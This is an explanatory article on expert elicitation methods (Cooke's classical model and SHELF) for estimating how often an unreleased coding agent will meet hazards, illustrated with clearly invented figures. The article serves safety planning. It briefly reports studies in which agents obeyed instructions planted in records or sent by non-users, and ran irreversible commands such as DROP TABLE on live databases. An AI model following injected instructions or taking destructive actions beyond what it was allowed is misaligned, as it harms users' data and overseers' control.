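# Structured expert elicitation of how often an unreleased AI agent will meet hazardous situations

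## What is being estimated, and why there are no counts to use

Expert elicitation is a family of formal procedures for turning specialists' knowledge of an uncertain quantity into a probability distribution. Engineers and scientists use it where data are missing or too sparse to count from, as in studies of earthquake hazard or nuclear waste storage. Here, the quantity is how often an unreleased AI agent will encounter a hazardous situation, meaning a defined state in which an ordinary mistake by the agent could cause serious or irreversible harm. Nobody can count these encounters before release because the agent has no users. The developer still needs an estimate to decide how much of the agent's safety training to devote to each kind of situation.

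### Training on a chosen mix

The working definition of an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Each use of a tool is a tool call. A coding agent repairing a failing test might list the files, open three of them, run the test, change a line and run the test again, which makes seven tool calls for one task.

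Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a practice task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this kind of training, uses a very simple version. Each task comes with its own database, which the agent reads and changes through tool calls. When the episode ends, a verifier checks the database's final state, and this check provides the only reward.

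In safety training, developers plant hazards in the training environment and make the reward depend on how the agent responds. In *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), language models write small simulated environments containing injected risks, and the reward combines usefulness with safety (an agent that refused every task would score very well on safety alone). OpenAI used a similar method for a commercial coding model, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card. It had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user's edits appeared mid-task, so it added a simulated user that made conflicting edits during training and rewarded the model for leaving them alone.

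Each hazard has a training share, the fraction of training episodes that contain it. Developers can choose this share, as they already do for whole subject areas. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports training on 21 environments at once, because training on a single one made the model severely worse elsewhere. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes setting target ratios between domains and correcting the sampling whenever fast-finishing domains began to crowd out slow ones.

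Setting a hazard's share of training episodes equal to its frequency in real use works badly when the hazard is rare. *Rufus-Air* used 3,072 episodes per training step. Suppose, with invented rates, that a hazard turns up in 2 of every 1,000 real tasks and that the agent mishandles it 5% of the time. A step would then contain about six hazardous episodes and an average of 0.3 failures, so roughly three steps in four would contain no mistake to learn from. Developers therefore oversample rare hazards. *FIRE* (2022), a method for edge-computing networks, drew rare failures more often in training than they occur in use and corrected for this with an importance weight, the deployed frequency divided by the training share. Calculating that weight requires the deployed frequency, which is unknown for an unreleased agent.

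### Meeting a hazard and mishandling it

The question "How often will this go wrong?" combines two rates. The encounter rate is how often the agent meets a given hazardous situation, per 1,000 tasks unless stated otherwise. The failure rate is how often it acts harmfully in that situation.

The clearest published separation of the two comes from Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. They took tasks in a set of simulated apps, planted four everyday hazards in them and ran 16 models. One hazard was a message from somebody other than the user asking for a change to the task, such as a contact who emails a different password to set. With all four hazards planted, that message reached the agent in 77.4% of runs. Where it did, agents obeyed it in 46.2% of runs, and over all runs the figure was 37.1%. (Multiplying 77.4% by 46.2% gives 35.8%. The small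 gap is unsurprising, since all three figures are averages over 16 models.)

The separation matters more for another of their hazards, an instruction hidden in a record. The instruction reached the agents in only 56.0% of runs. They followed it in 19.5% of those runs, but in only 10.2% of all runs. The lower figure makes the agents look more resistant than they were, because it includes runs in which they never saw the instruction.

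These exposure figures cannot substitute for a deployed encounter rate, because Lia and Dipta planted the hazards in every run. However, models that solved more of the clean tasks also came across more of the planted hazards. The encounter rate therefore depends on the agent as well as its surroundings, and a stronger agent may encounter more hazards than a weaker one did in the same office.

Most safety benchmarks measure only the failure rate. *SABER* (Hu, Tang et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 716 coding tasks built around hazards, and even the best model committed a harmful violation in more than 54% of cases. This shows how models behave inside a hazardous workspace, but a developer cannot learn from it whether users will bring the agent into such a workspace daily or once a year.

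For one hazard, the two rates combine with severity, the average harm that one failure does:

expected harm per task = encounter rate × failure rate × severity

Harm from several hazards adds up across them. An example makes the consequences easier to see. Coder 2 is an invented coding agent, a few weeks from release, and every number attached to it here is invented too. Its users will be software developers working in their own code, and it will make 40 tool calls per task on average. It replaces Coder 1, its predecessor, whose use the company has recorded. Two hazards worry the company:

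- Hazard A: readable credentials (passwords, keys or access tokens) that the task does not need.
- Hazard B: an irreversible command on data that the agent did not create.

Neither requires an attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) examined 72 incidents in which agents did harm in real use, and most of the harm came from incidents with no attacker. It attributed 23 of the incidents to a wrong target and 21 to unchecked authority.

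Suppose Coder 2 meets hazard A in 60 of every 1,000 tasks and mishandles it 2% of the time, with a severity of 1 unit. The expected harm is 1.2 units per 1,000 tasks. Suppose it meets hazard B in 12 of every 1,000 tasks and mishandles it 1% of the time, with a severity of 50 units. The expected harm from B is 6 units, five times as much, even though B is rarer and better handled. But if the estimated encounter rate for B is ten times too high, and the true rate is 1.2 per 1,000, the expected harm from B is only 0.6 units, half that of A. An error in the encounter rate makes the expected harm wrong by the same factor, however precisely the company measures failure rates on a benchmark.

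### Per what?

The same invented rate for hazard B can look trivial or nearly universal, depending on the unit. The table assumes one dangerous command per affected task, five tasks per session, 250 tasks per user per month, and encounters that are independent across tasks.

| Unit | Hazard B for Coder 2 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Tool call | 0.3 per 1,000 calls |
| Task | 12 per 1,000 tasks |
| Session | about 59 in 1,000 sessions contain at least one |
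| User, over a month | about 95% of users meet at least one |

If the expert is thinking of sessions and the analyst is thinking of tasks, the estimate will be off by a factor of about five, and neither of them will notice. The bottom rows also depend heavily on the assumption that encounters are independent. If one user in ten gives the agent access to live databases and the rest don't, all the encounters may fall on that tenth. The rate would still be 12 per 1,000 tasks, but the share of users affected would drop from 95% to 10%.

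Real data are often not counted per task. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, but it had no reliable way to link separate requests from customers' agents, so it analysed those one tool call at a time. Its estimate that 0.8% of actions appear irreversible is therefore a share of tool calls. Sampling by call also gives more weight to long tasks, because an agent that makes 400 calls contributes a hundred times as many observations as one that makes four. Converting this share to a rate per task requires knowing the number of calls per task and roughly how the irreversible calls cluster.

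### Writing a question with one answer

A question is usable if two people with complete access to the agent's logs after release, working separately, would arrive at the same number. If those two people would first have to ask what the question meant, the experts will have answered different questions, and their disagreement will be weak evidence of what they believe.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a case that shows how easily a sensible-looking definition can fail. Three developers on one team had turned off the step in which a person approves each command, because the confirmations slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials for production databases, the live systems that a business runs on. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents issued DROP TABLE, which deletes a database table and everything in it, against production systems.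 Each targeted a scratch table that the developer had recently made and meant to rebuild. A review found the actions authorised and benign, and no production data was lost. Salomon and colleagues present the case as an illustration and state that it is not evidence of how common such events are.

Did those two agents meet hazard B? One reader will say no, since the developer wanted the tables gone. Another will say yes, since the agents ran a deletion command on a live system with no person checking. A third may recall the phrase "data that the agent did not create" and point out that the developer had made the tables. All three readings are reasonable, and they could produce very different counts. The target question, the one whose answer the company wants, has to settle the matter beforehand:

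> Of every 1,000 tasks that users give Coder 2 in its first 90 days, in how many does the agent submit at least one command that would delete or overwrite data that it did not create during that task and could not restore with any command available to it in that session? Rebuilding the data from scratch does not count as restoring it. A task counts even if the user permitted the command.

Under this wording both DROP TABLE commands count as encounters, unless the database offered an undo that the agents could reach. Neither encounter was a failure, since both agents did what their users wanted. Whether a situation is hazardous depends on what an ordinary mistake could have done, and here the mistake would have been one wrong table name. The team's controls did not distinguish a scratch table from a critical one before the command ran.

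The failure rate should account for whether the agent had permission to act. Salomon and colleagues classify evidence about what an agent was allowed to do as supporting the action, contradicting it, or having unknown status. Coder 2's developer could score a command as a failure if the evidence contradicts it, score it as safe if the evidence supports it, and send it to a reviewer if the status is unknown.

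The wording will pick up minor events, such as deleting an old build folder, which lower the average severity. The company could split hazard B into production and development systems because, as Hu and colleagues point out, resetting a database can be routine in one and catastrophic in the other. It would have to do so before anyone answers. The wording will also miss cases where an agent spots the danger early and takes a reversible route, because the agent never submits the command. A more careful agent will therefore show a lower encounter rate. This seems acceptable because the wording defines an event that anyone can find in a log, but experts need to know about it.

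The estimate for Hazard A depends on what "readable" means. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, observes that agents inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment. If "readable" means that the agent could have opened the file, the answer for many users will be close to every task. *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), from GitGuardian, a security company that scans code for leaked credentials, examined machines hit by one software worm and found more than ten secrets on 44% of them. A narrower and more useful definition is that at least one tool call returns text containing a credential the agent does not need to finish the task. Expired keys should not count, but many credentials cannot be checked automatically (46% of the critical ones, according to GitGuardian). A workable rule is to count every credential unless a check has shown that it no longer works.

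A question about Coder 2 should also specify the counting method, including which detector is used and who decides doubtful cases. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three security scanners on the same 67,453 agent skills, which are reusable bundles of instructions and code. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both. This low overlap is not surprising, since the scanners look for different things, but the number of skills counted as suspicious depends on which scanner is used.

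### The counts that exist

Public counts of exposed credentials are large. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports 28.65 million new secrets in public commits (saved changes to a project) on the code-hosting site GitHub during 2025. It also reports 24,008 distinct secrets, 2,117 of them valid, in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools.

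None of these figures is a rate per agent task. The closest is the share of internal code repositories that hold at least one secret, which GitGuardian puts at 32.2%. Reading this as 322 encounters per 1,000 tasks could overstate or understate the rate. It could be too high because an agent correcting a typo may never open the file with the secret in it, and a key in a tool's configuration file is often one the task needs. But the repository figure is not an upper bound either, because tasks are concentrated in busy repositories, which may hold more secrets than quiet ones, and credentials also reach agents through chat messages and tickets.

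GitGuardian also reports that 3.2% of commits made with the help of Claude Code leaked a secret, against 1.5% of all public commits. These figures count leaked secrets, which are closer to failures than to encounters with a hazard, and GitGuardian cautions that people still decide what to accept and publish.

Incident catalogues have a worse problem. They can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody recorded how many tasks went by without an incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) indexes several hundred agent failures by mechanism and warns that the index is not an estimate of real-world risk.

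### Asking experts instead

An expert answers the question about hazard B with quantiles rather than a single number. A quantile is a value below which the truth falls with a stated probability. For Coder 2, an invented expert might put the 5% quantile at 2 per 1,000 tasks, the 50% quantile (the median) at 9 and the 95% quantile at 60. She thinks the rate is equally likely to be above or below 9, and has a one in twenty chance of exceeding 60. An analyst fits a curve through the three points to get an elicited distribution. The word "rare" would be too vague, because one expert may use it to mean 2 per 1,000 and another 60.

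Whether such numbers deserve trust depends largely on calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match observed outcomes over many questions. If an expert gives 5% and 95% quantiles for twenty quantities, about eighteen of the true values should fall between her quantiles. If only nine do, she is overconfident. A single question provides little evidence about her calibration.

Elicitation differs from an opinion survey mainly in that the analyst fixes the wording, the choice of experts, the evidence they receive and the rule for combining their answers before seeing any answer, and keeps a record that somebody else can check. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a safety benchmark for web agents, used an anonymous ten-minute survey in which ten senior stakeholders rated how critical various safety dimensions were. That is a reasonable way to choose what to test, but no later observation could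 prove a rating of "critical" wrong, whereas the estimate of 9 per 1,000 can eventually be checked against Coder 2's logs.

A literature search in 2026 found no published elicitation of an unreleased agent's encounter rates, though a developer may have run one privately. The closest published work is *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), in which experts give a best guess and an interval for each frequency and probability in models of how much a language model would help malicious actors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered judgements from 272 experts on 24 domains of risk, but these concerned catastrophic harm to society over five years, a much larger scale than one agent and one database table.

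Supporters of expert elicitation disagree about how to combine experts' estimates. Cooke's classical model weights experts by their scores on questions with known answers, SHELF brings a facilitated group to one agreed distribution, and Delphi and IDEA let experts revise their estimates in rounds. Others would leave out the experts and count hazardous encounters in the predecessor's recorded traffic, which for Coder 2 means the logs of Coder 1. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can be calibrated about an agent that nobody has used, how strongly the predecessor's rate should anchor the estimate, and how a developer should turn a distribution into a training share.

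## Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their scores on known questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, introduced the classical model in the late 1980s. Analysts have since used it to study nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. The model is named for an analogy with classical hypothesis testing, and most of the argument for the method is based on that analogy. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis. An expert who gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for many quantities makes a claim that can be tested against the true values. About 5% of those values should fall below her 5% quantiles, 45% between her 5% quantiles and her medians, 45% between her medians and her 95% quantiles, and 5% above her 95% quantiles.

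A laboratory would not base a safety decision on an untested instrument just because its maker had a good reputation. Cooke applies the same standard to experts, giving weight to their judgements only once they have done well on questions with known answers. Giving every expert equal weight assumes that differences between them don't matter, even though it looks neutral. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) point out in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* that nobody can refute that assumption without collecting data on how the experts perform.

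Cooke compares weighting experts to designing a bicycle, which obeys Newton's laws but does not follow from them. The weighting formulas are therefore design choices rather than consequences of probability theory, and the case for them depends on how well they have worked.

### From quantiles to weights

Each expert answers the target questions, such as the one about hazard B, and a set of seed questions in the same form. The seed questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows their answers, or soon will, while the experts do not. For each expert, the analyst then counts how many of the true answers fell into each of the four bins defined by that expert's quantiles.

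Suppose three experts, Ruth, Hana and Owen, each answer ten seed questions about coding agents. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the four bins would contain an average of 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 true values.

| Expert (invented) | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hana | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.31 |
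| Owen | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The calibration score starts from relative information, a measure of the gap between the observed shares *s* and the expected shares *p*, which are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Relative information is zero when the two sets of shares agree, and an empty bin adds nothing to it.

relative information = sum over the four bins of *s* × ln(*s* / *p*)

calibration score = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2*N* × relative information

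Here *N* is the number of seed questions. For Ruth, the two outer bins contribute 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.139 and the two inner bins contribute 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.094. The sum is 0.0444. Multiplying by 2*N* = 20 gives 0.89, and a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least that large 83% of the time. For Owen, the outer bins contribute 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) = 1.075 and the inner bins contribute 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = −0.324. The sum is 0.751. Multiplying by 20 gives 15.0, and the probability of a value at least that large is 0.0018.

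The score is a p-value, an estimate of how often a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, have a gap at least as large as this one. Ruth's 0.83 is the highest possible score on ten questions, because a perfect match would require half an answer in some bins. Owen's intervals were far too narrow. Six of the ten answers fell outside them, when he had implied that about one would. Cooke stresses that the analyst uses the p-value only to measure how well the data support each expert's probabilities, not to formally reject any expert.

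Calibration alone would be a poor basis for weights, because an expert could score 0.55 with extremely wide intervals if they contained all ten answers and five fell on each side of her medians. The second score, informativeness, measures how narrow an expert's distributions are compared with a spread-out background distribution that the analyst chooses. The background covers the smallest range containing every expert's quantiles and the true answer, if known, plus a margin that is usually 10% at each end. Cooke advises a log-uniform background for quantities that experts think about in orders of magnitude, which suits encounter rates. This background gives the range from 1 to 10 per 1,000 tasks the same probability as the range from 10 to 100.

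informativeness on one question = sum over the four bins of *p* × ln(*p* / *r*)

Here *r* is the share of the background distribution that falls in the bin. For hazard B, Ruth gives quantiles of 2, 9 and 60 per 1,000 tasks, Hana gives 5, 30 and 200, and Owen gives 20, 25 and 30. The background runs from about 1.3 to 317, with the margin taken on the logarithmic scale. Informativeness on this question is 0.23 for Ruth, 0.16 for Hana and 2.04 for Owen.

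In the simplest version of the model, called global weighting, each expert gets one weight for all questions, based on average informativeness over the seed questions:

weight = calibration score × average informativeness, or zero if the calibration score is below the cut-off

The analyst then divides each weight by the total, so that they sum to one. Suppose the average informativeness scores are 0.9 for Ruth, 0.8 for Hana and 2.0 for Owen, and the cut-off is 0.05. Ruth's product is 0.75 and Hana's is 0.25, so they get about 75% and 25% of the weight. Owen gets none because his calibration score is below the cut-off, and even without the cut-off he would have got less than 0.5%. Calibration scores within a panel usually differ by several orders of magnitude, while informativeness usually differs by less than a factor of three, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by being more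 informative.

The cut-off also ensures that an expert can get the best long-run expected score only by stating her real beliefs. The theory does not fix its value. Some analysts use 0.05 or 0.01. Others try every possible value and keep the one that gives the combined distribution the best score, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. A variant called item weighting uses each expert's informativeness on the question at hand, so she can reduce her own weight by giving widely spaced quantiles where she knows little.

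The last step is a weighted linear pool, which averages the experts' probabilities at every possible value of the rate.

| Estimate for hazard B, per 1,000 tasks (invented) | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2 | 9 | 60 |
| Hana | 5 | 30 | 200 |
| Owen | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Pool with performance weights | 2 | 12 | 140 |
| Pool with equal weights | 2.5 | 23 | 150 |

Removing Owen roughly halves the median and barely changes the upper end, which Hana's estimate dominates.

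Averaging the experts' quantiles would be simpler, but it can produce a distribution that matches no expert's view. Cooke and colleagues give the example of one expert whose 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another whose interval runs from 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives an interval from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as the experts' own intervals but overlaps neither of them. In Colson and Cooke (2017), *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, distributions made by averaging quantiles failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

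### Seed questions for a coding agent

The experts have to be uncertain about the answers to the seed questions for the same sort of reasons that they are uncertain about the targets. Cooke and colleagues recommend describing the measurement that would settle the target question if anyone could make it, and then looking for similar measurements that somebody has made but not published. For Coder 2, the ideal measurement is a count in its logs after release. The company can make similar counts in two places: in Coder 1's logs, and in staged internal use, where its own staff try Coder 2 before customers do. Some invented examples:

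- Of every 1,000 tasks that users gave Coder 1 in March, in how many did a tool call return a credential that the task did not need?
- Of every 1,000 tasks from customers with fewer than 20 developers, in how many did Coder 1 submit a command to delete files outside the project folder?
- In what share of Coder 1's sessions had the user turned off the step of approving each command?
- Of every 1,000 tasks that staff give Coder 2 next week, in how many will it submit a command that overwrites a colleague's commits?
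- Of the tasks next week in which Coder 2 connects to a database, what share will involve a production database?

For the last two, the analyst collects the experts' answers before the week begins and counts afterwards.

Seed questions cannot use published figures, because experts may remember them. An expert who remembers GitGuardian's finding that 32.2% of internal repositories hold a secret can set her median there, with very narrow quantiles around it. The true value will fall inside her interval and she will score high on informativeness, but only because she read the report. An expert who hasn't read it will score worse, even if she is just as good at judging what she doesn't know.

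The company's own staff raise a similar problem. An engineer who checks Coder 1's dashboard every morning may be the best-informed person available, but she already knows some of the answers. The analyst can draw her seed questions from records she cannot open, or ask her only about the coming week. Cooke also allows an expert to be a computer program, so a statistical projection from Coder 1's logs could join the panel and be weighted in the same way as the people. Only the questions about Coder 2's internal use would test the projection fairly, because its data would contain the answers to the others.

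Ten rates from one month of one agent's logs would also make a poor set of seeds, because the formula treats the ten results as independent. If Hana thinks users are more careful than they are, she will guess too low on nearly every question about careless users, and one mistaken belief will be scored as ten separate failures. Spreading the seeds over different hazards, customer groups and both agents reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. Each answer also needs to be based on many events. A rate based on three deletions in 20,000 tasks could easily have been double or half that in another month, so luck would partly decide which bin the answer fell into.

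Most studies use about ten seed questions, which Cooke describes as a compromise between measuring the experts' performance and tiring them out. To test how well so few questions identify poor experts, Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated a severely overconfident expert whose 90% intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time. On ten questions, her calibration score falls below 0.05 in 54% of cases, so she passes a cut-off at that level almost half the time. She also has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated expert, or 24% if there are only five questions. It takes about 20 questions to distinguish her reliably from good experts. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time is so close to perfectly calibrated that even 50 questions are not enough to detect the difference.

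Given these simulations, Owen's score of 0.002 in the invented panel is good evidence that something is wrong with his intervals, but the difference between Ruth's 0.83 and Hana's 0.31 is almost no evidence that Ruth is better calibrated. Their counts differ by a single answer, which landed above Hana's 95% quantile. Had it landed below her median, Hana would have matched Ruth's score and received 47% of the weight instead of 25%. Ten seed questions are enough to justify leaving Owen out, but not really enough to justify trusting Ruth three times as much as Hana.

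### The record on questions that set the weights

Analysts have applied the method fairly uniformly since 2006, which makes the studies comparable. Colson and Cooke collected 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They scored each combined distribution as though it were an expert, multiplying its calibration score by its informativeness. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. Equal weights did better only in a study of grants to enrol children in health insurance in Nebraska, which had a panel of four experts.

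That comparison favors performance weights because the analyst scores them on the same questions used to set them. Even so, when Colson and Cooke weighted every expert in proportion to their combined score, without choosing a cut-off to improve the result, equal weights were better calibrated in 30% of the studies.

The database's results for individual experts seem more important. Within a panel, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's, by geometric mean over the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later added 16 studies, and of the 516 experts in the combined 49, only 133, about a quarter, had a calibration score above 0.05. The experts were all answering questions from their own fields, such as volcanoes, airport safety and antibiotic resistance. A developer who chooses a panel by reputation should therefore expect most of its members to give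 unreliable intervals. Most of the panels did contain one or two experts who scored above 0.05, and the classical model is a way of finding them.

### Clemen's objection

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008), a decision analyst at Duke University, asked whether the weights improve predictions on questions other than those used to set them. He also questioned whether the scheme rewards honest answers on each variable. In most studies, the answers to the target questions aren't known in time to test the weights, so Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of the 14 studies he tried. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least that well about one time in five. Cooke (2008) agreed, in a published reply, that performance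 on other questions was the most important issue Clemen had raised.

On honesty, Cooke answers that scoring one variable at a time does not measure what a user of probabilities needs. For example, someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads gets the same score on every toss, so her total is the same after 100 heads in a row as after 50 heads and 50 tails. The classical model instead compares expected and observed frequencies over the whole set of questions. The incentive for honesty therefore holds in the long run, over many questions, which is all Cooke claims.

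Cooke objects that Clemen's test is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. Weighting them by how well they predicted the tosses gives them equal weight, so the combined probability of tails is 0.5. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the other's weight, and the combined probability of tails drops to 0.32. The test then scores that combination on the removed tail. Repeating this for each of ten tosses reduces the likelihood to about a hundredth of what it was with all the tosses included. Removing a question tends to favour whoever answered it badly, and the test then scores the new weights on that question.

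The bias is real in this example, but the example is a special case. If the score is a sum over tosses, then across all the sequences the coin could have produced, testing on one removed toss is a fair way to assess a method trained on one toss fewer. The classical model's score is not such a sum, so this defence of Clemen is incomplete. The coin example also can't be used to estimate how large the bias is in a real panel.

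Cooke also reports that weights changed sharply in a real study of how radioactive material disperses in the atmosphere when single questions were removed from a set of 23. Depending on which question was removed, one expert's weight ranged from 0.41 to 1, and another's from 0 to 0.59. He uses this to argue that Clemen's test mixes predictions from very different combinations. The result is also a difficulty for the classical model, because the weights depended heavily on individual questions even though the study had more than twice the usual number of seed questions.

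A better test removes more questions at once. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) split the seed questions in each of 62 studies into training and test sets in every possible way, using the training set to calculate the weights and the test set to score them. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 45 studies. Their medians were also closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions, but these predictions reuse the same questions in overlapping sets, so the real sample is the 62 studies.

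Colson and Cooke applied Eggstaff's code, with some errors corrected, to their 33 newer studies. They put 80% of the seed questions in the training set, so a study with ten seeds had 45 possible training sets of eight, each tested on the remaining two. Averaged over those sets, performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The typical ratio of the two combined scores was 1.44, down from 3.36 on the questions used to set the weights. With the 16 later studies included, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights scored higher in 42 of 49.

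The choice of 80% deserves some suspicion because the result depends on it. In 2013 Cooke recommended training on less than half of the questions and keeping at least eight for testing, but in 2017 he and Colson recommended nearly the opposite. With 20% to 40% of the questions in the training set, performance weights did better in only 19 or 20 of the 33 studies, which is compatible with chance. A larger training set is still preferable, because weights based on two or three questions are mostly noise and no analyst would use them. Coder 2's developer would use all ten of its seeds, so the 80% results are more relevant. However, Cooke invented the method and helped produce those results, and independent work has been less favourable. Lin and Cheng (2009) removed questions one at a time in 40 studies and found no significant difference, though Colson and Cooke report large discrepancies between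 Lin and Cheng's figures and those in the original studies.

Clemen's doubt about whether performance weights help on new questions now looks mostly answered. Performance weights have a higher combined score than equal weights because their distributions are much narrower, with about twice the informativeness in the 33 studies. They do not improve calibration on new questions, where their average calibration score across the 49 studies was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. For most purposes, the narrower distributions are worth the lower calibration, since a distribution that runs from 2 to 140 is already hard to act on. A developer whose main fear is underestimating hazard B has less reason to accept lower calibration.

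### Persistent differences between experts

Cross-validation gives weak evidence about any single study because the test sets are small. Cooke and colleagues therefore tested the assumption behind equal weighting more directly. They call this assumption the random expert hypothesis. It holds that experts in a panel differ in their scores only through luck, such as a bad day or an unfortunate choice of questions. If this were true, shuffling the answers among the experts would not change the spread of scores.

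For each of the 49 panels, they made 1,000 scrambled versions by randomly reassigning the answers to each seed question among the panel's experts. A scrambled expert might have one person's answer to the first question and another's to the second. In 20 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the scrambled versions, whereas chance would produce two or three such panels. They estimate that if they concluded that the experts differed in all 49 panels, they would be wrong in about 11.

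This is strong evidence that some experts are persistently better than others, at least over one set of seed questions. An analyst can still believe that Ruth and Hana differ and weight them equally, because ten questions are too few to show which of them is better. Cooke and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that rejecting the hypothesis also rejects equal weighting. Cross-validation is the way to test whether measured weights beat equal ones, and it shows a real but moderate advantage for measured weights.

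The method also depends on having a well-calibrated expert on the panel. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did best on new questions in studies where the best expert was well calibrated, while the number of experts and the number of seeds made little difference. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, where the best expert had a calibration score of only 0.03, performance weights did worse than equal weights for every size of training set. Nobody knows whether a panel on coding agents would include a well-calibrated expert. It is also disputed whether good scores on Coder 1 would carry over to Coder 2.

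The developer can at least test the weights on its own panel. Colson and Cooke suggest running the 80% test as part of each study and considering equal weights if performance weights do better only on the questions used to set them. For Coder 2, the test takes 45 short calculations once the seed answers are in. The company should decide before seeing the results which result would make it switch. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method of weighting but not any particular set of weights. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight in at least one training set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 across training sets.

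## SHELF, in which a facilitated group agrees on one distribution

In Cooke's classical model, the experts never discuss their estimates, so one expert's evidence cannot change another's mind. Suppose Ruth and Hana each estimate the encounter rate for hazard A by multiplying the share of tasks in which Coder 2 opens a configuration file by the share of those files that hold an unneeded credential. Ruth has read the design documents and knows that Coder 2 will open such a file in 20% of tasks, but she guesses that only 3% of the files hold a credential. Hana has audited customers' projects and knows that the share is 6%, but she assumes that Coder 2 will open the files in 10% of tasks, as Coder 1 did. Both arrive at 6 per 1,000 tasks, so any weighted average of their estimates is also 6. If they had shared their evidence, they would have estimated 12.

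No formula applied to their answers can recover the 12, because the answers do not contain the reasons. This is the main argument for behavioural aggregation, in which experts share their evidence and agree on one distribution. O'Hagan argues for it in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) but concedes that an unmanaged discussion can do harm. He and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a package of documents, templates and software for running a facilitated discussion. SHELF is one of three protocols in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014).

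### Private judgements first

A SHELF workshop has about four to eight experts and a facilitator, who manages the process and gives no estimate. Before the meeting, the organisers compile an evidence dossier and ask the experts to add anything missing. For hazard A, it might include Coder 1's counts, Coder 2's design documents and GitGuardian's figures for exposed secrets. The experts keep the dossier at hand during the workshop because people give too much weight to evidence that comes easily to mind, such as last month's incident. They then practise on an unrelated quantity. An invented example from EFSA uses the area of the Mediterranean.

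Each expert next privately writes down a plausible range for the target. The facilitator tests the range by asking the expert to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside it. If she wouldn't think that must be a mistake, she should widen the range. She then gives her median, followed by her lower and upper quartiles, the values that the true rate has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below.

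This order is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to start from a number already in mind and adjust too little. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people on his courses for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in the 2011 census, and for the probability of more than 2 million. People who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both. So the facilitator suggests no values in SHELF's first round. The expert also writes down both ends of her range before she chooses a median, so the two ends should pull the median in opposite directions and roughly cancel out.

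O'Hagan also distrusts the 5% and 95% quantiles that Cooke's method usually uses. He asked a group for a taxi journey time that they were 95% sure the driver would not exceed, and for one that they were "almost sure" the driver would not exceed. Whichever question came first, the average answer was about 90 minutes. He acknowledges that this was one small sample, but it suggests that people asked for a 95% bound name a number that feels safe. Cooke's model addresses this with a calibration score that penalises experts whose bounds are too narrow, while SHELF does not rely on these bounds at all.

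Instead of giving quartiles, the expert can use the roulette method, placing counters in about ten bins to show how probable each range of values is. It is easy to use, but people tend to spread the counters too evenly or arrange them into a pleasing shape. O'Hagan recommends quartiles, or tertiles, which divide the range into three equally likely parts.

For hazard A, a fourth expert, Mei from customer support, joins the panel.

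| Private judgement, per 1,000 tasks (invented) | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Hana | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Owen | 16 | 20 | 25 |
| Mei | 10 | 25 | 62 |

### The rational impartial observer

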